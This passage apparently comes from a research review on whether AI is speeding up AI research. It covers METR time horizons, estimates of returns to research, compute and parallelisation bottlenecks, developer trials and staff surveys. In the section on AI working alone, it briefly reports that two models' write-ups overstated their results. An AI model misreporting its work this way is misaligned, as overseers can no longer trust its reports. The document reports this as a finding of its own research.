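If the doubling time of METR's horizon really has shortened, one explanation is a single change to a faster exponential. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) finds that horizons have grown about tenfold a year since 2024, compared with about threefold before. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024.

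The post suggested that companies had found a new source of progress in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The compute used for it can grow very fast while it is a small share of the total. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of training compute and grows tenfold a year while the total grows 3.5-fold, it makes up 23% after three years and two-thirds after four. After that, it cannot grow much faster than the total, so the post predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027.

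More recent evidence points to a further acceleration instead. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's internal models on a similar index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8; The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that a one-time jump at Claude Mythos could explain the public models' scores alone, but that this explanation is hard to maintain given the unreleased models' scores. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) A continuously rising growth rate fits two accelerations in two years better than a single step does, though two separate steps would fit as well.

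Faster growth in computing power is another possible cause. *METR Time Horizons* cites a finding by Whitfill and colleagues that training compute and horizons have both historically grown three- to fourfold a year. If companies expanded compute faster, horizons could accelerate with no change in the returns to research. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration, but compute for experiments and for running AI researchers could still have contributed.

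Software's share of the growth depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Compute that grows 3.5-fold a year doubles 1.8 times a year. If training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the figure Chan and colleagues use, it doubles 2.7 times a year, and software accounts for about 60% of the combined growth. If efficiency doubles every eight months, software's share is 45%. This calculation assumes that doubling efficiency raises the horizon as much as doubling compute. It also counts as software progress any improvements that researchers could find only because they had more compute for experiments.

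The split matters for the feedback loop, because a shortage of money or factories would not stop software from improving on existing chips.

### The measuring scale

The horizon could also accelerate because of how METR measures it. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, which is one of several possible scales, and the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another. In chess, for example, when a player's Elo rating rises linearly, their odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially.

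*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examines how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

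This does not explain away the recent acceleration. METR estimates that the best models' time horizon took 21 months, from March 2023 to December 2024, to grow from 4 minutes to 40, mostly through the easy range. It then took only 14 months to grow from 40 minutes to 12 hours, a range where each doubling is a real increase in difficulty. On Fithian's scale, the acceleration would look even greater.

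Tasks much longer than those in METR's set could bring the opposite problem. A worker who can manage a one-month project can perhaps also manage a one-year project, because the longer one mostly needs more of the same skills. Difficulty would then level off as tasks got longer. Suppose difficulty is 1 − 1/L for a task of L hours, which gives 0 for one hour, 0.5 for two and 0.9 for ten. If ability starts at 0 and rises by 0.1 a month, the horizon is two hours after five months, ten hours after nine and infinite after ten. The horizon grows hyperbolically even though ability rises linearly and is only 1 when the horizon becomes infinite.

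METR accepts a version of this argument. An AI that could do any intellectual work a person can would have an infinite time horizon, so the horizon should eventually grow faster than exponentially. There is little data on when this speedup will happen or how sharp it will be. METR notes that in one forecasting model, changing the assumption about the speedup moves the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. A hyperbolic horizon would therefore matter for predicting what AI can do, but would not by itself show increasing returns to research.

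### What data would separate the curves

The table shows how much the horizon would grow from today under three assumptions. The hyperbola starts with the same 131-day doubling time as the first exponential and reaches infinity after three years. The second exponential uses the shortest doubling time in METR's interval for models since 2023.

| Time from now | Exponential, 131 days | Exponential, 107 days | Hyperbola |
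|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.6-fold | 3.3-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 1 year | 7-fold | 11-fold | 11-fold |
| 18 months | 18-fold | 35-fold | 56-fold |
| 2 years | 48-fold | 113-fold | 584-fold |

For the first year, the hyperbola stays between the two exponentials or level with the faster one, so new models could not distinguish it from an exponential, however many were tested, unless METR first narrowed its estimate of the current doubling time. After 18 months, the hyperbola is 1.6 times as high as the faster exponential. The estimate for a single model can be off by a factor of two in either direction, which is too imprecise to detect that difference. Six models would reduce the error to a factor of about 1.3, which would be enough if their errors were independent, but they are not independent because all the models attempt the same tasks. Adding many long tasks would therefore help more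 than testing many more models.

Those tasks would have to be very long. If the horizon is 16 hours today, the two curves would reach about 560 and 890 hours after 18 months, or roughly three and five months of full-time work. METR would need to time people of similar skill on tasks of every length up to at least these, and use the same tasks for successive models. Without records of the computing power behind each model, researchers could not tell whether even a clear hyperbola came from better returns to research or from faster spending.

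## Estimates of the returns to AI research

The returns ratio r measures how many times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, which helps to separate better returns from faster spending. Most published estimates for AI are close to the threshold of 1.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

If research effort grows by a steady n a year, technology settles at a growth rate of g = λn/β. Since r is λ/β, it follows that

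r = g/n

If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months and research effort every twelve, r is 12/9, or about 1.3. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) recommends dividing doubling times in this way only for rough estimates.

Dividing technology growth by effort growth gives r only once technology growth has settled. The ratio is too low while technology growth is accelerating and too high while it is slowing. For example, if λ = 1 and β = 0.5, so that r is 2, and effort grows by 50% a year, technology growth converges to 100% a year. The ratio is 1 if technology growth is measured at 50% on the way up, and 4 if it is measured at 200% on the way down.

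How long growth takes to settle at its long-run rate depends on λ, because the gap between the current and long-run rates roughly halves each time S^λ doubles. Tadepalli estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. At that pace, the gap halves in ten months if λ is 1 and in four years if λ is 0.2. Growth may not have settled yet, in which case r is higher than the shortcut estimate.

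AI's contribution to research causes an error in the other direction. Tadepalli assumes that AI did only a small share of the research during the period the estimates cover. Once AI systems do much of it, staff numbers understate the growth of research effort, and dividing by them overestimates r.

Even a long data series can contain little information for telling λ and β apart. Erdil and colleagues had 67 years of figures on productivity and research effort in the US economy, but the two series rise so closely together that they are worth about three independent observations for this purpose. They estimated r at about 0.25 but could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort as measured had no effect on productivity.

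### Estimates from chess to language models

Computer chess has unusually good data. Programmers have updated the chess program Stockfish frequently since 2013, and its ratings show how much less computing power each version needs to reach a given strength. Erdil and colleagues compared these gains with the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes.

For AI itself, researchers usually have only an average rate of efficiency growth. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) compares such rates with the number of papers published in each field. It also measures research effort by OpenAI's staff and spending on computing power since late 2022. Efficiency doubled about 1.6 times a year, while a weighted average of the two inputs doubled about 1.7 times, which gives an r of 0.96.

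The research organisation Forethought has published two more estimates of r. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) put it between 1 and 4. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, used a central value of 1.2 in its simulations.

| Source | Field | Measure of research effort | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
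| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | Tests of changes to Stockfish | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | Range chosen for simulations | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Published papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | Published papers | About 1.2 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Published papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
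| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | OpenAI's staff and computing power | 0.96 | – |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | Staff at AI companies | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only one range lies entirely above 1, and the OpenAI figures for the same field give a value just below 1. The estimates are also not independent, because Ho helped develop the statistical method in the chess study and then used it for the paper counts.

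Estimates of r depend heavily on whose effort is counted. Counting only papers on language leaves out some of the work behind language models, which use "residual connections", a way of passing information between layers that came largely from computer vision. Counting only one company's staff leaves out the academics whose ideas it uses. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has grown more slowly than company research, so including it would lower the measured growth of effort and raise the estimate of r.

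Tadepalli's figures show how large this effect can be. In the main estimate, efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, and dividing that growth by the growth of staff at leading AI companies gives the r of 1.07. If the measure of effort also includes computing power for experiments, r falls to 0.8. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23% a year, and using that growth rate instead gives an r of 4.4.

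The measure of efficiency matters even more. Tadepalli combines four estimates, and the last column shows the r that each would give on its own, assuming the same growth in staff.

| Evidence on efficiency | Doubling time | Weight | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, without hardware gains | 7 months | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Computing power to train language models | 8.4 months | 1/6 | 1.15 |
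| Computing power to train image classifiers | 9 months | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Training gains that do not depend on the scale of the model | About 8 years | 1/6 | 0.1 |

Leaving out the last row, which carries one-sixth of the weight, would raise the combined r from almost exactly the threshold to 1.26, well above it.

### Efficiency and capability

Models with a single r assume that many weak researchers can substitute for one good one. Tadepalli's model avoids this assumption by dividing research into tasks and separating efficiency from capability. As technology, A, improves, each chip's work on automated tasks rises in proportion to A^η, and the share of tasks that only humans can do, 1 − α, shrinks in proportion to A^−μ. The model holds the numbers of human researchers and chips fixed.

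However efficient the chips become, the human-only tasks set an upper limit on research output:

limit = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

L is the number of human researchers, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is zero, halving the share of tasks that only humans can do doubles the limit, as in the extreme case of Aghion and colleagues' model. With Tadepalli's main value of 0.61, halving that share raises the limit almost sixfold, because extra work on automated tasks can partly make up for a shortage of work on human-only tasks.

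Progress keeps accelerating only if two ratios are both above 1:

efficiency ratio = λη/β

capability ratio = λμ/((1−σ)β)

If efficiency improves fast enough but capability does not, AI becomes very productive at some tasks while people struggle to keep up with the rest. In the opposite case, AI can do almost everything, but the same chips are spread over more tasks and do too little work on each. In this model, any self-sustaining acceleration ends in a finite-time singularity, even though AI never takes over every task.

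With steady growth, each ratio becomes a comparison of growth rates. The efficiency ratio is the 1.07 in the table of published estimates. Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon. The calculation assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. It also requires an estimate of how research work divides between short and long tasks. Judging by METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work.

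The horizon has recently grown almost sevenfold a year, partly because of additional computing power. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth, on a logarithmic scale, to software, which alone would have lengthened the horizon about 2.4-fold a year. A 2.4-fold increase cuts the human-only share to about 31% of its previous size and raises the limit on research output roughly 20-fold, or 4.3 doublings. Research effort doubles about 1.24 times in the same year. Dividing 4.3 by 1.24 gives a capability ratio of about 3.5 (3.45 with Tadepalli's unrounded inputs).

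Both ratios are above 1, but every input is uncertain. Tadepalli therefore drew 200,000 random combinations from the plausible range of each.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both ratios above 1, so progress explodes | 49% |
| Only the capability ratio above 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency ratio above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

The 49% depends on the ranges that Tadepalli chose, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. A small shift in the efficiency estimate would change it substantially. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth explode, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

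Efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations, and Tadepalli considers this a firmer result. It depends on METR's tasks being typical of AI research. Only 15 tasks longer than four hours have measured human times, and none took more than 18.5 hours. If AI improves more slowly at work that is hard to score, such as choosing research directions, the capability ratio could be much lower than 3.45.

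### Ten times faster in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues ask how quickly progress would accelerate if AI did all AI research and nothing else held progress back. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Research effort then rises in proportion to software quality, A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), or A^0.39.

Each doubling of quality then makes growth 1.31 times as fast. Growth becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, so all nine take 17 months. After that, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

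The calculation is cautious in one respect because it starts from today's pace, even though replacing thousands of human researchers with the equivalent of millions might speed up research immediately.

But the timing depends on λ and β separately, and the data hardly distinguish them. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, which Ho and Whitfill themselves call unrealistic. The table repeats the calculation with other values.

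| Assumptions | Gain in efficiency before progress is ten times faster | Time |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1.40, r = 1.39 (Chan and colleagues) | 370-fold | 17 months |
| λ = 1, r = 1.39 | 3,900-fold | 23 months |
| λ = 0.5, r = 1.39 | 15 million-fold | 44 months |
| λ = 1, r = 1.07 | 2 quadrillion-fold | 91 months |

Software may not have room for the larger gains. Davidson and Houlden assume that, after full automation, efficiency could improve between a million-fold and ten quadrillion-fold before reaching its limits. At the lower end of that range, the last two cases would reach the limit before progress became ten times faster. An r barely above 1 may therefore produce only a modest acceleration, although it would produce an explosion if software could improve without limit.

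### Whether experiments need more chips

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, so extra researchers are of little use if they have to wait for chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out how this affects the threshold when AI does the research and the stock of chips is fixed. The effect depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour.

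| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1: more thought can replace experiments | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r above 1/(labour's share of research input) |
| Below 1: progress needs both | β below zero |

If the elasticity is below 1, even an r of 5 is not enough. Ideas would have to get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

One study estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This suggests that one can replace the other, with an elasticity of 2.58. But the largest models also grew, so if a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the best current model, each experiment became more expensive, and the estimate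 drops to −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Neither estimate is very reliable. The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed that it was always one-third of the computing power used for training. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, which is what they meant to study with the second estimate.

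Ho and Whitfill consider the middle case, an elasticity of 1, and estimate that computing power makes up about two-thirds of research input. With that share, doubling the number of AI researchers on the same chips raises effective research effort by only 26%, so r has to exceed 3 instead of 1. No central estimate in the table of published values is close to 3.

This adjustment may be too severe, because better software can also reduce the compute that experiments need. If researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed size, doubling software efficiency lets them run twice as many experiments as well as twice as many AI researchers. But if experimental models have to keep up with the best models, researchers can't run more experiments, because better algorithms improve both kinds of model. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs,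 but nobody has shown how far these can replace large ones.

Even a strict bottleneck would allow a large acceleration. The forum post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that, under a standard formula with an elasticity of about 0.83, unlimited AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster. There would be no singularity, and progress would slow once ideas became too hard to find at that pace. Cunningham and colleagues add that shortages of human labour, training compute or data could weaken the feedback loop.

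### Gains that need larger models

The usual estimates of r assume that a better algorithm reduces the compute needed for training by the same factor for small and large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade.

Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the innovations helped only slightly, and equally at every size they tested. The large exception was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to Transformers, the kind behind today's language models. At a modest level of performance, a Transformer needed about one-eighth of the computing power that an LSTM did, and at a higher level one twenty-ninth. Extrapolating to the largest models of 2023, they estimate that switching to early Transformers reduced the computing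 power needed by a factor of 352.

They reconstruct a total gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from the switch to Transformers and from a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more at larger scales. Only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. The eight-year doubling time in Tadepalli's list, and the r of 0.1 listed with it, come from this 2.6-fold gain.

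This matters for a software explosion because the number of chips stays fixed. Part of the efficiency growth attributed to research came from applying the same ideas to larger models, and it would stop if the models stopped growing. Chan and colleagues agree that this probably makes existing estimates of r too high.

An r of 0.1 is too pessimistic, though. A company with a fixed stock of chips could still discover something like the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching to the Transformer brought about a 77-fold gain at the scale of 2017, without any further growth in computing power. Only the later increase in that gain depended on larger models. Their own largest models also had just 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), so the figures for 2023 are a very long extrapolation.

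Because of scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that use "mixture of experts", a method in which only part of the network processes each word. Efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but it doesn't grow relative to an ordinary Transformer, because that advantage is always twofold. With Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, r would be about 0.6 with the LSTM as the baseline and zero with the ordinary Transformer.

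Other omissions lower the estimates of r. Most cover only the initial training of a model and leave out later improvements from reinforcement learning and better tools. Chan and colleagues also point out that more capable AI may be worth more than a larger number of ordinary researchers.

### Many researchers and little time

The equations behind r allow any amount of progress in any amount of time if enough researchers work at once. Trammell (2026) finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, often over several rounds.

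AI research also has steps that must be done in order. Much of the computation in a training run has to wait for earlier steps, so more chips allow more runs at once but do not shorten each one. Chan and colleagues note that the longest runs take three months or more. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating one another's work and combine their findings.

Trammell therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work in parallel. Better tools, such as software for coordinating teams of AI agents, raise this limit. If the limit rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual threshold for r still applies. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology, progress still explodes, but later. If it rises more slowly than the technology, automation may lead to faster exponential growth without further acceleration.

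In Trammell's model, an explosion on fixed chips still requires an r of at least 1, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. Past data cannot show whether an explosion would follow, because human researchers have probably never been numerous enough to reach the limit. The limit might start much higher for AI researchers, since copies of a model share the same knowledge and can exchange results without years of training, though they may also share the same blind spots.

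Trammell suggests measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time. If 1,000 agents achieve little more than 100 do, the limit is near. Repeating the test as coordination tools improve would show how fast the limit rises. The test would also provide information about λ, which is hard to estimate from the historical data.

### Does rising cost rule out an explosion?

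El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that the record already refutes the idea of an intelligence explosion, because each gain should take less effort if AI were improving itself. Instead, yearly research spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 percentage points to 3.6 over roughly the same period. Points gained per dollar fell about 20-fold.

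The fall in yearly gains is expected on any test with a maximum score. Suppose a model answers half the questions correctly, so its odds of a correct answer are 1 to 1. The table shows its later scores if the odds double every year, and if the yearly growth factor rises from 2 to 2.5, 3, 3.5 and then 4.

| Year | Score, steady growth | Gain in points | Score, accelerating growth | Gain in points |
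|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – | 50% | – |
| 1 | 67% | 16.7 | 67% | 16.7 |
| 2 | 80% | 13.3 | 83% | 16.7 |
| 3 | 89% | 8.9 | 94% | 10.4 |
| 4 | 94% | 5.2 | 98% | 4.4 |
| 5 | 97% | 2.9 | 99.5% | 1.4 |

Steady exponential improvement produces almost the same decline that El Louadi reports, and accelerating improvement ends with even smaller gains. MMLU scores therefore cannot show whether progress was slowing or accelerating.

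The same spending figures give the opposite result when progress is measured on a scale without a maximum. Spending rose from $52 billion to $250 billion in five years, or about 2.3 doublings. At Tadepalli's rate, algorithmic efficiency doubled 6.7 times in five years. Dividing the efficiency doublings by the spending doublings gives an r of about 2.9. This estimate is unreliable because the spending data come from firms that track investment and may include much besides research. But it shows that El Louadi's conclusion results from the choice of MMLU rather than the rise in spending.

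The argument that each gain should take less effort than the last would fail even with a better measure, because progress per unit of effort can keep falling right up to a singularity. Rising effort is evidence against an explosion only if r is below 1.

El Louadi also presents a smooth curve of falling error in language models as evidence that no self-improvement has begun. The curve comes from applying a standard formula for how error falls with scale to the growth of computing power, so it would look smooth whether or not software progress had accelerated.

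His claim that people still designed the important advances of 2023 to 2025 is better supported. The feedback loop had not closed, so companies had to pay for almost all the growth in research effort. Their rising costs show what progress required under those conditions. Predicting what happens once AI supplies the effort also requires knowing how much AI already speeds up research.

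## Experiments, surveys and company reports on AI speeding up AI research

A returns ratio above 1 leads to acceleration only if better AI also adds enough research effort. Researchers have looked for that effect in experiments, surveys and company records.

### Fifteen per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much effort better AI would have to add. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and look for values for the three elasticities whose product has to exceed 1:

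- **Efficiency from research effort.** They set this at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
- **Capability from efficiency.** Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. They infer this from the way scores rise with training compute, assuming that a better algorithm helps as much as a larger training run.
- **Research effort from capability.** They have almost no direct evidence for this one.

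They therefore calculate how large the third must be. If the first is 1, doubling efficiency must double research effort. A gain of 4.5 points must then double effort, or raise it by about 15% per point with continuous compounding. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

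Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's first coding agent. Studies from that time found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, so doubling efficiency would raise research effort by roughly half rather than doubling it.

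The threshold depends on r. If r is 1.89, the estimate for language models based on counts of published papers, the threshold falls to about 8%, so 9% would be enough.

Cunningham and colleagues think 9% is probably too high for the period. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and human work is only one input to research. If human work is a third of the input and computing power is the rest, making people four times as productive raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or 3% per point. The calculation also mixes models, since staff were describing their work with Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points run up to Opus 4.8.

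However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the first eight points made research 1.3 times as productive and the next eight brought productivity to four times its starting level, the gain was 3% per point in the first half and 14% in the second. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of pattern because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

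They also describe a way to estimate the missing elasticity from company budgets. If a company spends efficiently, each input's share of spending matches its contribution to research. Older data on trading model quality against quantity suggest that one ECI point is worth as much as having 15% to 30% more AI researchers. The threshold would be reached only if a company spent between half and all of its research budget on running AI researchers.

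No company publishes that share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for coding by its models had grown 100-fold in six months. A share cannot exceed 100%, so this one must have started at 1% or less, but it could have ended anywhere from near zero to 100%.

### Developers with and without AI

The most direct way to measure AI's effect is to let people use it for some tasks and not for others. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced developers to list real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, then decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, according to METR's 2026 update on the study. According to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* ("Does AI really make coding faster?"), the developers had expected AI to speed them up by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had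 sped them up by 20%.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the original group (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new group (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

METR considers even these results unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. If AI saved 90% of the time on half of all tasks and 10% on the other half, and developers submitted only the second half, the measured saving would be 10%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made people less willing to work without AI.

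The true effect in late 2025 was therefore probably larger than the measured one, but nobody knows by how much. The trials also cover maintenance of existing software, which is only part of AI research. Their most useful result for judging later evidence may be the gap of about 40 percentage points between the developers' estimate of the effect and METR's measurement.

### AI working on research problems alone

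Other tests give AI a research problem to solve on its own. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method, so the test no longer measured whether they could invent it.

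In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two open-ended research questions that human researchers had already worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but the agents evidently didn't fail because they couldn't write and run the code.

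AI does much better when the goal is a number it can check. Cunningham and colleagues note that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, though the same models often fail at complex debugging. In one contest, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply, but progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements, with each 1% costing roughly $2,500 in labour.

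If agents usually run out of ideas this quickly, running more of them adds little research effort. But a better model might find improvements that the last one missed, so each generation could make more progress before running out of ideas.

METR (2026) warns that benchmark problems of this kind are often unlike the work at leading AI companies. An agent can do well on a textbook problem and still be unable to improve an algorithm that experts have already optimised heavily. Such tests could also understate AI's effect, because AI that fails every test of independent research could still greatly speed up the people who use it.

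### Value, speed and what people report

Surveys are cheap and can cover whole jobs instead of selected tasks. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

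The two can differ because people use AI for things they would not otherwise have bothered to do. METR gives the example of a researcher who builds an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the time it would once have taken, but whose project hardly needs one, so the time saved adds little to the research.

Even the lower figures may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the public work of only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the developers in the 2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

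The trend in these estimates is more reliable than their level, since exaggerating by the same factor every year would not change the proportional rise. On one of the questions about value, the median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times. Respondents expected a smaller proportional rise in the coming year than in the past one. But they estimated the 2025 figure from memory, a year later.

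The fourfold speed-up reported at Anthropic comes from a Slack poll of 130 employees. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. By October 2026, staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported an average gain of about 12 times, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months before, according to The Indian Express. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called these answers very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because making individuals faster does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

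### Share of work, success rates and lines of code

Company records avoid the problem of self-reporting, but most of them measure something other than the speed of progress.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. Chan and colleagues put the figure for March at 1% and describe AI-led work as work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

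If AI took over 26% of the work and people spent the freed time on the other 74%, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if much of Claude's share was work that nobody would have paid a person to do, and larger if AI also helped people with the remaining 74%, which the estimate leaves out. By this calculation, even a rise in AI's share of the work from 1% to 26% need not speed up research dramatically.

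In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

How much time this saves depends on how long a failed attempt takes. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and setting up and checking an AI attempt takes half an hour. If the attempt fails, the person does the task from scratch. At a success rate of 23%, trying AI first saves only 6% of the time on average. At 46%, it saves 29%. If setup and checking take an hour, trying AI first adds 10% to the average time at the lower success rate and saves 13% at the higher one.

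Doubling the success rate can therefore increase the time saved nearly fivefold, or turn a loss of time into a gain. This is one reason to expect each step in capability to add more research effort than the last, at least until AI succeeds most of the time. Success rates are hard to compare across months because staff choose which tasks to give to AI, and may choose harder ones as the models improve.

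Lines of code are the easiest thing to count and the hardest to interpret. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what this implies for research. In the version of his argument that METR (2026) published, researchers divide their time between coding and other work, and do more coding when AI makes it cheaper. With U for the overall speed-up of a researcher, g for the speed-up in coding, M for the increase in code and σ for the ease of substituting code for other work, the model gives

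M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

When M is 8, U hardly depends on σ. If researchers originally spent half their time coding, U is 2.7 when σ is 0.5, 2.8 when σ is 1 and 2.9 when σ is 2. The original division of time matters more. If coding took up only 30% of the time, U is 1.9 when σ is 1.

Kwa presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR dispute it. One reader objected that code that is easier to produce lets a company test more ideas without finding good ones any more often. The model cannot account for this because it assumes the extra code results from a sensible decision about what research needs.

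According to Infobae's October 2026 report on Anthropic's securities filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times its 2024 level. If coding originally took half of the time and σ is 1, the model would give a speed-up of nearly seven times. No independent measurement of Anthropic's progress shows a speed-up close to that, which is another reason for doubt.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

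The alternative is to measure progress itself and ask how much of any acceleration comes from AI. METR did this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Over 11 weeks, it studied Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key staff.

METR's best estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI began growing 1.9 times as fast as before.

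Attributing the acceleration to AI is harder than detecting it. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but could not account for how long it has lasted. METR had already ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though the estimate is very uncertain. Staff told METR that AI's contribution came mostly from assisting people, and less from working by itself.

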